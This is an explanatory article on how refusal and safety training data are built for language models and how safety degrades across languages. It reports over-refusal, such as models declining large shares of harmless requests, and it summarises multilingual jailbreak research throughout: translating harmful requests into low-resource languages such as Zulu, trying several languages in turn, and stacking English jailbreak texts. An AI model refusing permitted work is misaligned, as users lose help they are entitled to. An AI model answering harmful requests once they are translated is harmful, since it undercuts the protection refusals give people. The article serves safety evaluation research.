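# Language gaps in synthetic refusal and safety training data

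## How refusal data are made and why most are in English

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A model with no other training will continue nearly any document, including harmful ones. Developers therefore train it further to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a burglary. Much of this training relies on safety dialogue data, which pair user requests with model replies to show when to refuse and when to help. People write some of these pairs, and other language models generate a growing share, known as synthetic data. Most of the public data are in English or derived from English, although models trained on them answer users in dozens of languages.

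### What an example contains and where it enters training

In a refusal training pair, a user might ask how to break into a neighbor's house, and the reply declines, usually in a sentence or two. A carefully built dataset also includes similar but harmless requests, such as a user who has lost their keys asking how to get back into their own house, with replies that help. Without these, a model can end up refusing any request that mentions a lock. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generate the harmful and harmless requests from a single sentence frame, so that the two differ in little more than a phrase.

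Safety material can be added as early as pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in general text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes refusal dialogues for this stage, along with short moral lessons that a language model wrote from them. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce good replies to prompts. For that stage, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them built on safety prompts, roughly the same proportion as in the open training recipe Tulu 3. In preference training, the model sees two replies to one request and learns to favor the better one. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a dataset in this format for 12 European languages. For every harmful request in it, the preferred reply is a refusal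 and the other reply complies.

Safety examples make up a small part of these mixtures. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), about 5% of the data are unsafe samples. Even at 10%, a mixture of 300,000 conversations would contain only 30,000 safety examples, or 500 per language if split evenly across 60 languages.

### A synthetic pipeline, step by step

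A pipeline starts from a harm taxonomy, the list of harm categories that determines which requests the dataset contains and how each one is labeled. Krasnodębska and her coauthors took 14 crime categories from the taxonomy of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model (a classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe), and crossed them with ten styles of attack. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, lists more than 120 categories, about double the number in the list it started from, partly to cover culture-specific harms. Pipelines for other languages tend to reuse an existing list. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) converted an English dataset for training guard models into eight more languages and kept the English taxonomy for all of them. If the list has no category for a harm, the later steps are unlikely to produce examples of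 it in any language.

The next step is to collect seed prompts, the original requests from which the rest of the data are derived. For K2, six annotators wrote about 1,200 of them, and the developers added existing collections such as HarmfulQA, whose 1,960 prompts are in English. Neuwinger and colleagues took all their seeds from two English datasets. They say native seeds are scarce because recruiting native speakers for such unpleasant work is slow and expensive, and because human red-teaming, in which people deliberately probe a model for harmful answers, rarely reaches low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) at any scale. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that translation is still the main way of making datasets for these languages. RefusEU is a partial exception because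 its example prompts were originally in Polish, and a commercial service translated them into the other 11 languages, including English.

A language model then turns the seeds into paraphrases, translations and new requests of the same type. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 2,500 English seeds into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The generator has usually had safety training of its own, however, so it may refuse to translate harmful requests. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of toxicity classifiers, encountered such refusals when it used a safety-tuned Llama model as its translator. The selective-translation study avoided them by sending every unsafe sample to Google's conventional translation service, which does not refuse, and using a language model for the rest, so the harmful and harmless parts of its dataset come from different translators. Joshi and colleagues also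 used Google's service, which did best in their internal comparison, and they chose the model that adapts their texts to a new culture partly because it does not refuse harmful material.

For RefusEU, one Llama model then wrote the refusals, and a copy of that model with its refusals disabled wrote the harmful answers used as the rejected half of each pair. Non-English replies can drift into the wrong language, which English replies seldom do, so the pipeline also ran a language-identification check and removed replies in the wrong language.

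The last step is filtering, usually by guard models or a model judge, which is a language model that grades replies or screens generated examples. Filtering can remove most of the data. Krasnodębska and colleagues generated more than 100,000 prompts per language and finished with a little over 4,000 pairs in each. They kept a prompt only if two guard models both labeled it unsafe, because the two disagreed noticeably. A later manual audit of 1,200 samples found that every preferred reply was a valid refusal. This is good evidence for the quality of the replies, but it doesn't show what the filter removed.

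Judges and guard models tend to work best in English, so Joshi and colleagues translate each finished sample back into English and keep it only if its safety label matches that of the English original. This check doesn't require a guard model that understands Thai or Hindi, but it also doesn't examine the Thai or Hindi text, and one bad back-translation is enough to discard a sound example. Earlier in the pipeline, after a model adapts a sample to the new culture, four models label it again, and the sample is kept only if the majority agrees with the original English label. This filter removes requests that were harmless in English but become offensive in the new setting, even though they might have been the most useful examples.

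### Translated, localized and natively written data

Non-English examples come in three kinds. Translated data are examples translated from English or another source language with their content unchanged. Localized data are translated examples that replace the original people, groups, places or institutions with ones from the target culture. Natively written data are examples that speakers of the language composed from scratch. For the harmless English request "How do I politely turn down an invitation to Thanksgiving dinner?", the three kinds might look like this in German:

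| Kind | German request | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | Wie lehne ich eine Einladung zum Thanksgiving-Essen höflich ab? | How do I politely turn down an invitation to Thanksgiving dinner? |
| Localized | Wie lehne ich eine Einladung zum Weihnachtsessen höflich ab? | How do I politely turn down an invitation to Christmas dinner? |
| Natively written | Meine Schwiegermutter will, dass wir Heiligabend schon wieder zu ihr kommen. Wie sag ich ihr ab, ohne dass sie beleidigt ist? | My mother-in-law wants us over on Christmas Eve yet again. How do I get out of it without offending her? |

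The translated version is in perfect German but asks about a holiday that few Germans celebrate. Localization replaces the holiday but keeps the neat structure of the English question, while the native writer's version begins with a mother-in-law. Harmful requests differ in similar ways. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a request for a joke at the expense of Jews is adapted for an Indian setting by making Sikhs the target, but the form of the request and the type of harm still come from the English sentence. The same researchers acknowledge that their model sometimes made only surface changes or returned the text unchanged.

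### Attack success, over-refusal and resource level

Two error rates recur in almost every study of refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests × 100%

A lower attack success rate is safer. Researchers report the opposite error, over-refusal, as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Either figure alone can mislead, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful requests, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the harmful requests and refused 3.2% of the harmless ones. Some of those refusals may be defensible, because human raters agreed with only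 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

Resource level is a looser term for how much text in a language is available for training. *Translate, then Detect* measures it by the number of documents in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual web collection with about 428 million documents in German and 280,000 in Amharic. Each research team decides where to draw the line between high-resource and low-resource languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) follows an earlier grouping that puts Vietnamese among the high-resource languages and Swahili among the low. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) uses Swahili as its middle tier. RefusEU counts Polish and Czech as low-resource, and English and five western European languages as high-resource. Averages for "low-resource languages" therefore can't be compared between papers without checking which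 languages each average includes.

### How much of the supply is English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), the fullest count of datasets, reviews 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are in English only. Ten are in Chinese only, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each. The other 16 combine English with at least one other language. One of these 16 covers 106 languages, all by automatic translation from English, while the other 143 datasets in the review together cover 31 languages.

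Most of the datasets the review found (112) were made for evaluation, and only six consist of examples of good conversations made specifically for training. The total therefore overstates how much material developers have for training refusals, in English and in other languages. The review also suggests that reuse perpetuates the imbalance between languages. More than half of the datasets from 2024 (34 of 59) took some or all of their entries from older ones, up from under a quarter the year before. Because the older datasets are mostly in English, the ones built from them are too.

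Safety research papers also focus mostly on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology. It excluded the 28% that were unrelated to model safety and recorded which languages each remaining paper studied. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth of the English total. Smaller languages appear mostly in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, alongside about 30 other languages, which leaves little room for anything specific to Afrikaans. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mention that the language they study is English.

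The survey found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so it will have missed work on toxicity or hate speech that uses other words. It also covered only ACL venues, which the survey team chose as the most linguistically diverse in the field, so it probably understates the language gap.

Datasets that claim to cover many languages also deserve some suspicion. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* audited about twenty of them for Hausa, Swahili and French, checking where the text in each language came from, who annotated it and whether anyone can obtain it. Claims of coverage that held for the collection as a whole routinely did not hold for individual languages.

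### What developers do and what they have promised

Commercial training data are mostly secret, so evidence about them is indirect. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty offered broad multilingual support, and five reported safety training and red-teaming in several languages. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers. Its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) states that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones. The brief gives no figures for this, but the Forum's members train such models themselves. It also states that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

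Some of the same companies had made a public promise five months earlier. On 19 February, at a summit in New Delhi, India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, 2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the companies behind them, with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. The two commitments are voluntary (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The first is to publish aggregate statistics on how people use AI. The second, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), is for companies and governments to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for evaluation in under-represented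 languages and cultural contexts, with flexibility over tools and methods.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call this commitment a massive step forward but worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They point out that a health test translated from English may leave out the questions Indian users actually have about tuberculosis. The commitment also covers only evaluation, so a company could honor it in full while continuing to train refusals in English.

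### Two different gaps

The phrase "language gap" covers two shortages with different remedies. The first is a lack of examples in one language of a harm already covered in another. Burglary is a global harm, one recognized across the world, and a request for help with it means the same in Hausa as in English. The training data lack only the Hausa example. Translation can in principle supply it, but may be unnecessary if cross-lingual transfer is strong enough, that is, if behavior trained in one language appears in another.

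The other shortage concerns harms that the taxonomy never listed. Yong and colleagues mention the word "banana", which in South-East Asia can disparage people of Asian descent who, in the speaker's view, have traded their own culture for Western values. Translation cannot supply this example, because people compiling English insults would not think to include it. Recognizing such a local harm takes knowledge of a particular culture or history, so people with that knowledge have to find the examples. The Frontier Model Forum cites an exercise in Singapore in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries elicited over 1,000 stereotypes from language models in regional languages.

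The Forum's brief calls the two problems multilingual and multicultural weaknesses and recommends testing them separately as well as together. Separate tests help identify why a model failed. If a model answers a Swahili request that depends on a local insult, it may have failed to refuse because its refusals are weak in Swahili generally or because it did not recognize the insult. Only a comparison with a globally recognized harm, also in Swahili, can begin to distinguish these causes.

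## What happens when harmful requests are translated

The most direct test for a language gap is to translate harmful requests that a model refuses in English and see whether it still refuses them. The first results, in 2023, were alarming. Small open models still do noticeably worse outside English, while some of the strongest commercial models showed no gap in a recent test of four languages. The measured gap also depends heavily on how a study counts failures.

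### The first results

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public English collection, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's most capable model, and translated its replies back into English. They sorted the replies by hand into those that engaged with the request, those that refused, and unclear ones that did neither. The table gives their results for English, Bengali and the four languages they classed as low-resource.

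| Language | Harmful reply | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

The study is better known for its finding that 79% of requests got a harmful reply in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The same measure was 22% for the four mid-resource languages, which include Bengali, and 11% for the four high-resource ones. This measure is relevant to an attacker who can try several languages in turn. In Zulu alone, 53% of requests got a harmful reply.

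GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, but most of its other replies were unclear and useless to an attacker. Often it just identified the language or translated the request into English. It also misread some requests, for example mistaking a hacking "script" for a theatre script.

The same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported similar findings with more careful translations in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. Their test set, MultiJail, has 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a red-teaming dataset that Anthropic had released. Native speakers translated every prompt into nine languages, and a second group checked a sample. The paper classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Of the nine, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese are high-resource (above 1%), Bengali, Swahili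 and Javanese are low-resource (below 0.1%), and Arabic, Korean and Thai are in between.

In English, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe replies to less than 1% of the prompts. In the high-resource languages, the rates were 4.3% for ChatGPT and 3.6% for GPT-4. In the low-resource languages, they were 14.9% and 10.2%, about three times as high.

Those figures are for people who simply ask in their own language. Deng and colleagues also imitated a deliberate attacker by adding a popular English jailbreak, a text written to make a model ignore its safety training. Language mattered much less once the jailbreak had broken the refusals. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and averaged 81% in the other nine languages, with little difference between high-resource and low-resource ones.

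Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4, but their results differ widely. By the any-language rule, the rate was 23% for MultiJail's three low-resource languages and 79% for the four that Yong and colleagues used. Different prompts and better translations may explain part of this gap. But the rates for Bengali, which both teams tested, were almost the same, at 13.3% with machine translation and 12.7% with human translation. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the choice of languages, especially Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which MultiJail doesn't include.

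XSafety, another early benchmark, covers ten widely spoken languages and 14 categories of harm with 2,800 prompts. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes its translations as manual, but Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, describe them as automatic. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) applied XSafety to four widely used models and found them less safe outside English. The hardest category consisted of requests with no violent wording, where a model has to know that the action described would injure someone. Refusing these requests therefore depends more on how well the model understands the language.

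### Counting only requests that were safe in English

GPT-4 failed so rarely in English that nearly all its harmful replies in Zulu could count as an effect of translation. Many other models fail often in English as well, and a high unsafe rate in Zulu may then have little to do with Zulu. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, deals with this by counting only the requests that a model answered safely in English:

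bypass rate = requests safe in English but unsafe in translation ÷ requests safe in English × 100%

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and answers 90 of them safely. When the requests are translated into Zulu, 27 of those 90 get an unsafe reply, so the bypass rate is 27 ÷ 90, or 30%. If 8 of the 10 requests that failed in English also fail in Zulu, the raw unsafe rate in Zulu is 35%, but that includes the 8 requests that also got unsafe replies in English.

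Migone applied this measure to ten widely deployed models in 78 low-resource languages. The models' mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests they had handled safely in English.

The bypass rate is biased because it counts replies that change from safe to unsafe but ignores those that change from unsafe to safe. A model that answered one harmful request in five at random, whatever the language, would have a bypass rate of 20% even though translation made no difference. Some of the bypass rate in any study could come from such random inconsistency, and sending the English requests twice would give a rough idea of how much.

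Migone urges caution about the model rankings because nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same replies. The overall range is therefore more informative than any claim that one model is safer than the model ranked next to it.

The second caution is that bad translations may partly explain why failures were concentrated in largely the same language families for every model. Those families also tended to have degenerate translations, meaning garbled or repetitive text. But the models differed in which families they had the most difficulty with, and those differences remained after all of Migone's controls, so bad translations alone are less likely to explain them.

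Migone is also vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to a company press release (Welo Data, 2026). The company sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in developers concluding that they need more. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study. The study covered ten models and 79 languages, including English, and collected more than 210,000 replies, or roughly 266 per model in each language. The prompts came from existing collections, including AdvBench and MultiJail. Commercial translation systems translated them, people checked samples, and an automated grader scored the replies. This account appeared in December 2025, so if the study is the same, the models were already at least ten months old when the paper came out in October 2026.

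Welo Data's figures are raw unsafe rates, and they show why conditioning on English helps. In the worst-affected group of models, the unsafe rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points outside English. In another group it rose by less than 6 points, but these models had high unsafe rates in every language. Welo Data also found that the odds of an unsafe reply were 60–90% higher in the Niger-Congo family (which includes Zulu, Swahili and Yoruba) and the Nilo-Saharan family than in low-resource Indo-European languages.

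### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A model that misunderstands a request still replies, and the scoring method determines whether that reply counts as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested three models on 50 requests in low-resource languages and scored the replies with three methods. The attack success rate was 96.0% with a method that looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a model fine-tuned for scoring, and 2.7% with the strictest method. When the researchers read the replies of one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. The first method counts such replies as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrase.

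Yong and colleagues had seen GPT-4 do the same thing in Hmong and Guarani, but they read the replies themselves and labeled these cases unclear. Their 53% figure for Zulu is therefore more reliable than a similar figure from an automatic search for refusals would be.

Misunderstanding can also make a model look safer than it is. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Human annotators recorded whether each model understood the request and whether its reply was harmful. Most of the models refused less often and gave more harmful answers in the translations. But where comprehension was poor, models mostly appeared safe because they failed to engage with the request. Poor comprehension was the main obstacle in Yoruba. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource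 languages* (2026) found something similar in longer conversations, where models gave fewer harmful replies in Xhosa and Zulu but produced more gibberish and irrelevant text.

If a model gives harmless replies in Yoruba only because it understands little Yoruba, its attack success rate could rise as its Yoruba improves, unless its refusals improve at the same pace. A low attack success rate in a low-resource language is therefore hard to interpret without a separate measure of comprehension, which few of these studies report.

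### The gap in recent models

Several small open models still refuse unsafe prompts noticeably less often outside English. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, and its refusal rate fell significantly in nine of 11 languages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts about as often in every language, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% elsewhere.

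*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the same Llama model with 75 harmful prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages. The note contrasts this with the 79% from 2023 and finds the drop consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That comparison is weak because it compares a small open model with GPT-4 on different prompts. The 79% also counts success in any of four languages, while the 9.3% is an average over single languages. The 2023 rates for single low-resource languages, which ranged from 16% to 53%, are a fairer comparison. The new rate is still lower, but the experiments differ in so many ways that it isn't clear better training is the reason.

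Other open models have similar gaps. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo, Gemma and both Apertus models gave harmful replies to translated requests 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals. However, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of the 61 model configurations it examined were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

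Commercial models generally do better. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* found that single translated requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu were ineffective against five commercial chatbots. Zulu had been the most effective language in the 2023 tests of GPT-4.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026) compares 14 models from several developers, using 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. It scores safety from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 in English and 1.00 over all four languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, went from 0.91 in English to 0.89 over all four. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Because the four-language score includes English, its average for the other three languages was about 0.49. Two DeepSeek models and GPT-4o scored slightly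 higher over all four languages than in English. Across the 12 models that scored below 1.00, the mean drop was only 0.03, or about 0.04 when English is compared with the other three languages.

These differences are far smaller than Migone's bypass rates might suggest, but the two studies measure different things. Migone used 78 low-resource languages, while AIR-BENCH Live used only three languages besides English. An average can also hide changes that cancel out, with some replies becoming less safe in translation and others safer. The bypass rate counts only the replies that become less safe.

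A score of 1.00 is also limited because, once a model handles every English prompt safely, a test needs harder prompts or less common languages to find any remaining weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. A result from four languages may therefore not hold for Hausa or Hmong. A perfect score for one model also doesn't guarantee the same for its successors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

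### Local subjects in translated requests

Most of these tests start from general English collections, but IndicSafe is built around South Asian subjects such as caste, religion, health rumors and politics. Researchers with regional, linguistic and political expertise wrote its 500 prompts in English. Native speakers then translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu, with instructions to preserve intent over literal wording. A quarter of the prompts are harmless controls.

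Pattnayak and Chowdhuri sent the translations to ten models and had GPT-4o label the 60,000 replies. It labeled 50.5% safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. Grok-3 gave safe replies 84% of the time, while nearly half the replies from Qwen1.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, were unsafe. The total includes replies to the harmless controls, so the 18.7% is not an attack success rate. If all the unsafe replies came from the other prompts, the unsafe rate for those would be about 25%.

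The label stayed the same across all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. One prompt, which asks whether Brahmins are superior to other castes, got an "unsafe" label in Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take the low agreement as evidence that safety training does not transfer reliably between languages.

The 12.8% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different label in just one of the 12 languages breaks agreement. If each language independently matched a prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84^12). A change from "safe" to "refusal" also breaks agreement, although neither reply is harmful. The judge also makes errors. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The models probably do behave inconsistently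 across these languages, but the 12.8% figure exaggerates how much of that inconsistency is dangerous.

IndicSafe also shows that a test translated from English can cover more than Western concerns if its writers know the region. Most translated tests were not written by people with that knowledge. AdvBench and MultiJail can show whether a model refuses their English prompts once they are translated into Zulu or Javanese, but not how it handles local harms that those prompts leave out.

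## Whether the language itself causes the failures

When a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili, the cause may be the language, but it may also be that the model is unreliable in every language, that most models answer that request, or that the translation changed its meaning. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both how hard each question is and how able each student is from one set of answers. Their results suggest that the language alone explains very little, at least for commercial models and widely spoken languages.

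### A separate term for each cause

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the 315 MultiJail prompts in English and nine other languages. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing about 1.9 million replies, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply was safe.

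The probability of a safe reply depends on a score, z:

P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

z = α × (θ + δ − β − γ − τ)

| Symbol | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Robustness | How safely a configuration behaves across all languages |
| β | Prompt hardness | How difficult a prompt is to answer safely in any language |
| γ | Language difficulty | A shift that applies to every prompt in one language |
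| τ | Prompt-specific difficulty | The extra difficulty of one prompt in one language |
| δ | Model-language adjustment | How much better or worse one configuration does in one language |
| α | Discrimination | How sharply a prompt separates robust configurations from weak ones |

English is the baseline, so γ, τ and δ are all zero in English. In other languages they can be positive or negative. A negative τ means the prompt is easier to handle safely in that language than the other terms predict.

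Suppose a configuration with a robustness of 1 receives a fairly easy prompt, with a hardness of −1 and a discrimination of 1. In English, z is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the probability of a safe reply is 0.88. In another language, with δ still at zero, a language difficulty of 0.5 and a prompt-specific difficulty of 1 reduce z to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. Only a third of that loss in z comes from the language as a whole, and the rest is specific to this prompt. Discrimination changes the size of the effect. At 2.72, the average in the study, the same shifts would reduce the probability from over 99% to about 80%.

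The replies alone aren't enough to separate γ from τ. If every prompt were one point harder in Swahili, raising γ by one or raising every τ by one would give the same predictions. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues pick the 40 prompts that behave most similarly across languages as anchors and hold their τ close to zero. They tested this selection method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. With realistic gaps, between 2.5% and 27% of the anchors were wrong, depending on how many prompts had gaps, and the method always did better than choosing at random. It did worse than choosing at random when half the prompts had gaps and all the gaps pointed the same way. Separating language difficulty from prompt-specific difficulty therefore depends on the assumption that a good many prompts behave alike in every language.

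### How little the language predicts

A simpler test doesn't depend on the anchors. If the language were the main cause, knowing it should help predict whether a reply is safe. Zhang and colleagues scored several predictors by the chance that each ranks a randomly chosen safe reply above a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The language alone scored 0.53. The configuration alone scored 0.70, and adding the language raised this only to 0.71, so large language effects in opposite directions probably aren't canceling out between models. The record of the same prompt in the same language scored 0.89, and the full item response model scored 0.94.

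The model also worked when the researchers left one language out of the fitting and then predicted the replies in it, with an average score of 0.875. Most of what determines whether a reply is safe therefore seems to be common to all ten languages.

Low-resource languages did get less consistent replies. Over the ten repeats, prompts in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili more often got a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on another. A user who gets a safe reply may therefore get an unsafe one by asking again. The inconsistency also adds to the random variation in Migone's bypass rates for such languages.

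### Prompts that fail in one language

Language and harm category together accounted for only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so the remaining gaps must come from particular prompts rather than from the language as a whole.

The first possible cause is bad translation. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the MultiJail translations and found noticeable problems in about 11%, although Deng and colleagues had used native translators. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, and its effect was concentrated in a few severe errors. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming up a car, and in Chinese, a request about drugging someone's drink became a question about secretly drinking it. Six such errors were among the most extreme gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. Some of these gaps are therefore faults in the test,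 since a model that explains how to warm up a car has not failed to refuse a harmful request.

The car prompt also distorts Zhang and colleagues' broader finding that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. Its versions in seven languages account for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Without them, the average τ for theft among the top 100 falls from 4.02 to about 2.1, below the average for hate speech (2.29). Weapons are a better example of a physical crime category with large gaps, since their 16 entries average 2.70.

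Some accurate translations also had large gaps. Native speakers looked at 30 of them and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, often because the prompt assumed a US institution. One prompt asked for a person's Social Security number, and another involved the FBI and US extradition law. In five of the 12, the native speaker found the translated request less threatening, less specific or different in tone. A Bengali request for a Social Security number may not look like the start of identity theft. This explanation is plausible, but 30 prompts is a small sample, and without the same annotation for prompts that had no gap, it isn't clear whether US references are more common among the failures.

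Individual values of τ also deserve some caution because the model gives each prompt one discrimination value for all ten languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested that kind of assumption by fitting a separate item response model in each language, using about 100 open models' answers to translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between languages for mathematics was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. If safety prompts behave similarly, Zhang and colleagues' model may record some changes in discrimination as prompt-specific difficulty. Their robustness estimates are more reliable, because they hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues fitted a version without discrimination.

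Dhar and colleagues also found that, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. In Swahili, the figure was over 60% on both tests. Prompt-specific gaps are therefore normal in translated tests and aren't by themselves evidence of a weakness in refusal training.

### Models that are least safe in English

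Most surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in any of the other nine languages. These include all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones. Since most models appear four times, counting configurations makes the pattern look broader than it is. With one configuration per model, the pattern applies to six of 16 models: four versions of Grok, one DeepSeek model and one other.

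Misunderstanding the language could produce the same result, so Zhang and colleagues had a smaller OpenAI model flag replies in which Grok had evidently failed to understand it.

| Language | Unsafe replies from Grok | Replies flagged as not understanding | Unsafe replies after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
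| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The correction changes each rate by less than a percentage point. It would miss a reply that misread the request and answered a harmless version of it, because the instructions count any engagement with the content as genuine. But Bengali had the lowest unsafe rate of the four and almost as few flagged replies as English, so incomprehension is unlikely to be the main explanation. Most of the difference between English and Bengali came from the versions of Grok that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their unsafe rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions.

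Zhang and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal. The prompts may lose some of their force in translation, since people wrote them in English, many while trying to get harmful answers out of an English-speaking assistant. The researchers doubt this, partly because the reversal also appears on XSafety. That is weak evidence, since they describe the XSafety prompts as English originals too. Their better argument is that every model received the same prompts and only some showed the reversal. Even so, a loss of force might matter most for the models that the English wording could sway.

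*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, in Korean. The benchmark covers threats to national security and public safety, and its prompts use tricks such as role-play, which red-teamers had refined in English against mostly American models. Native speakers translated the prompts. For prompts without local references, 12 of 14 models gave less harmful replies in Korean than in English, and the average harm score fell by about 10 points out of 100.

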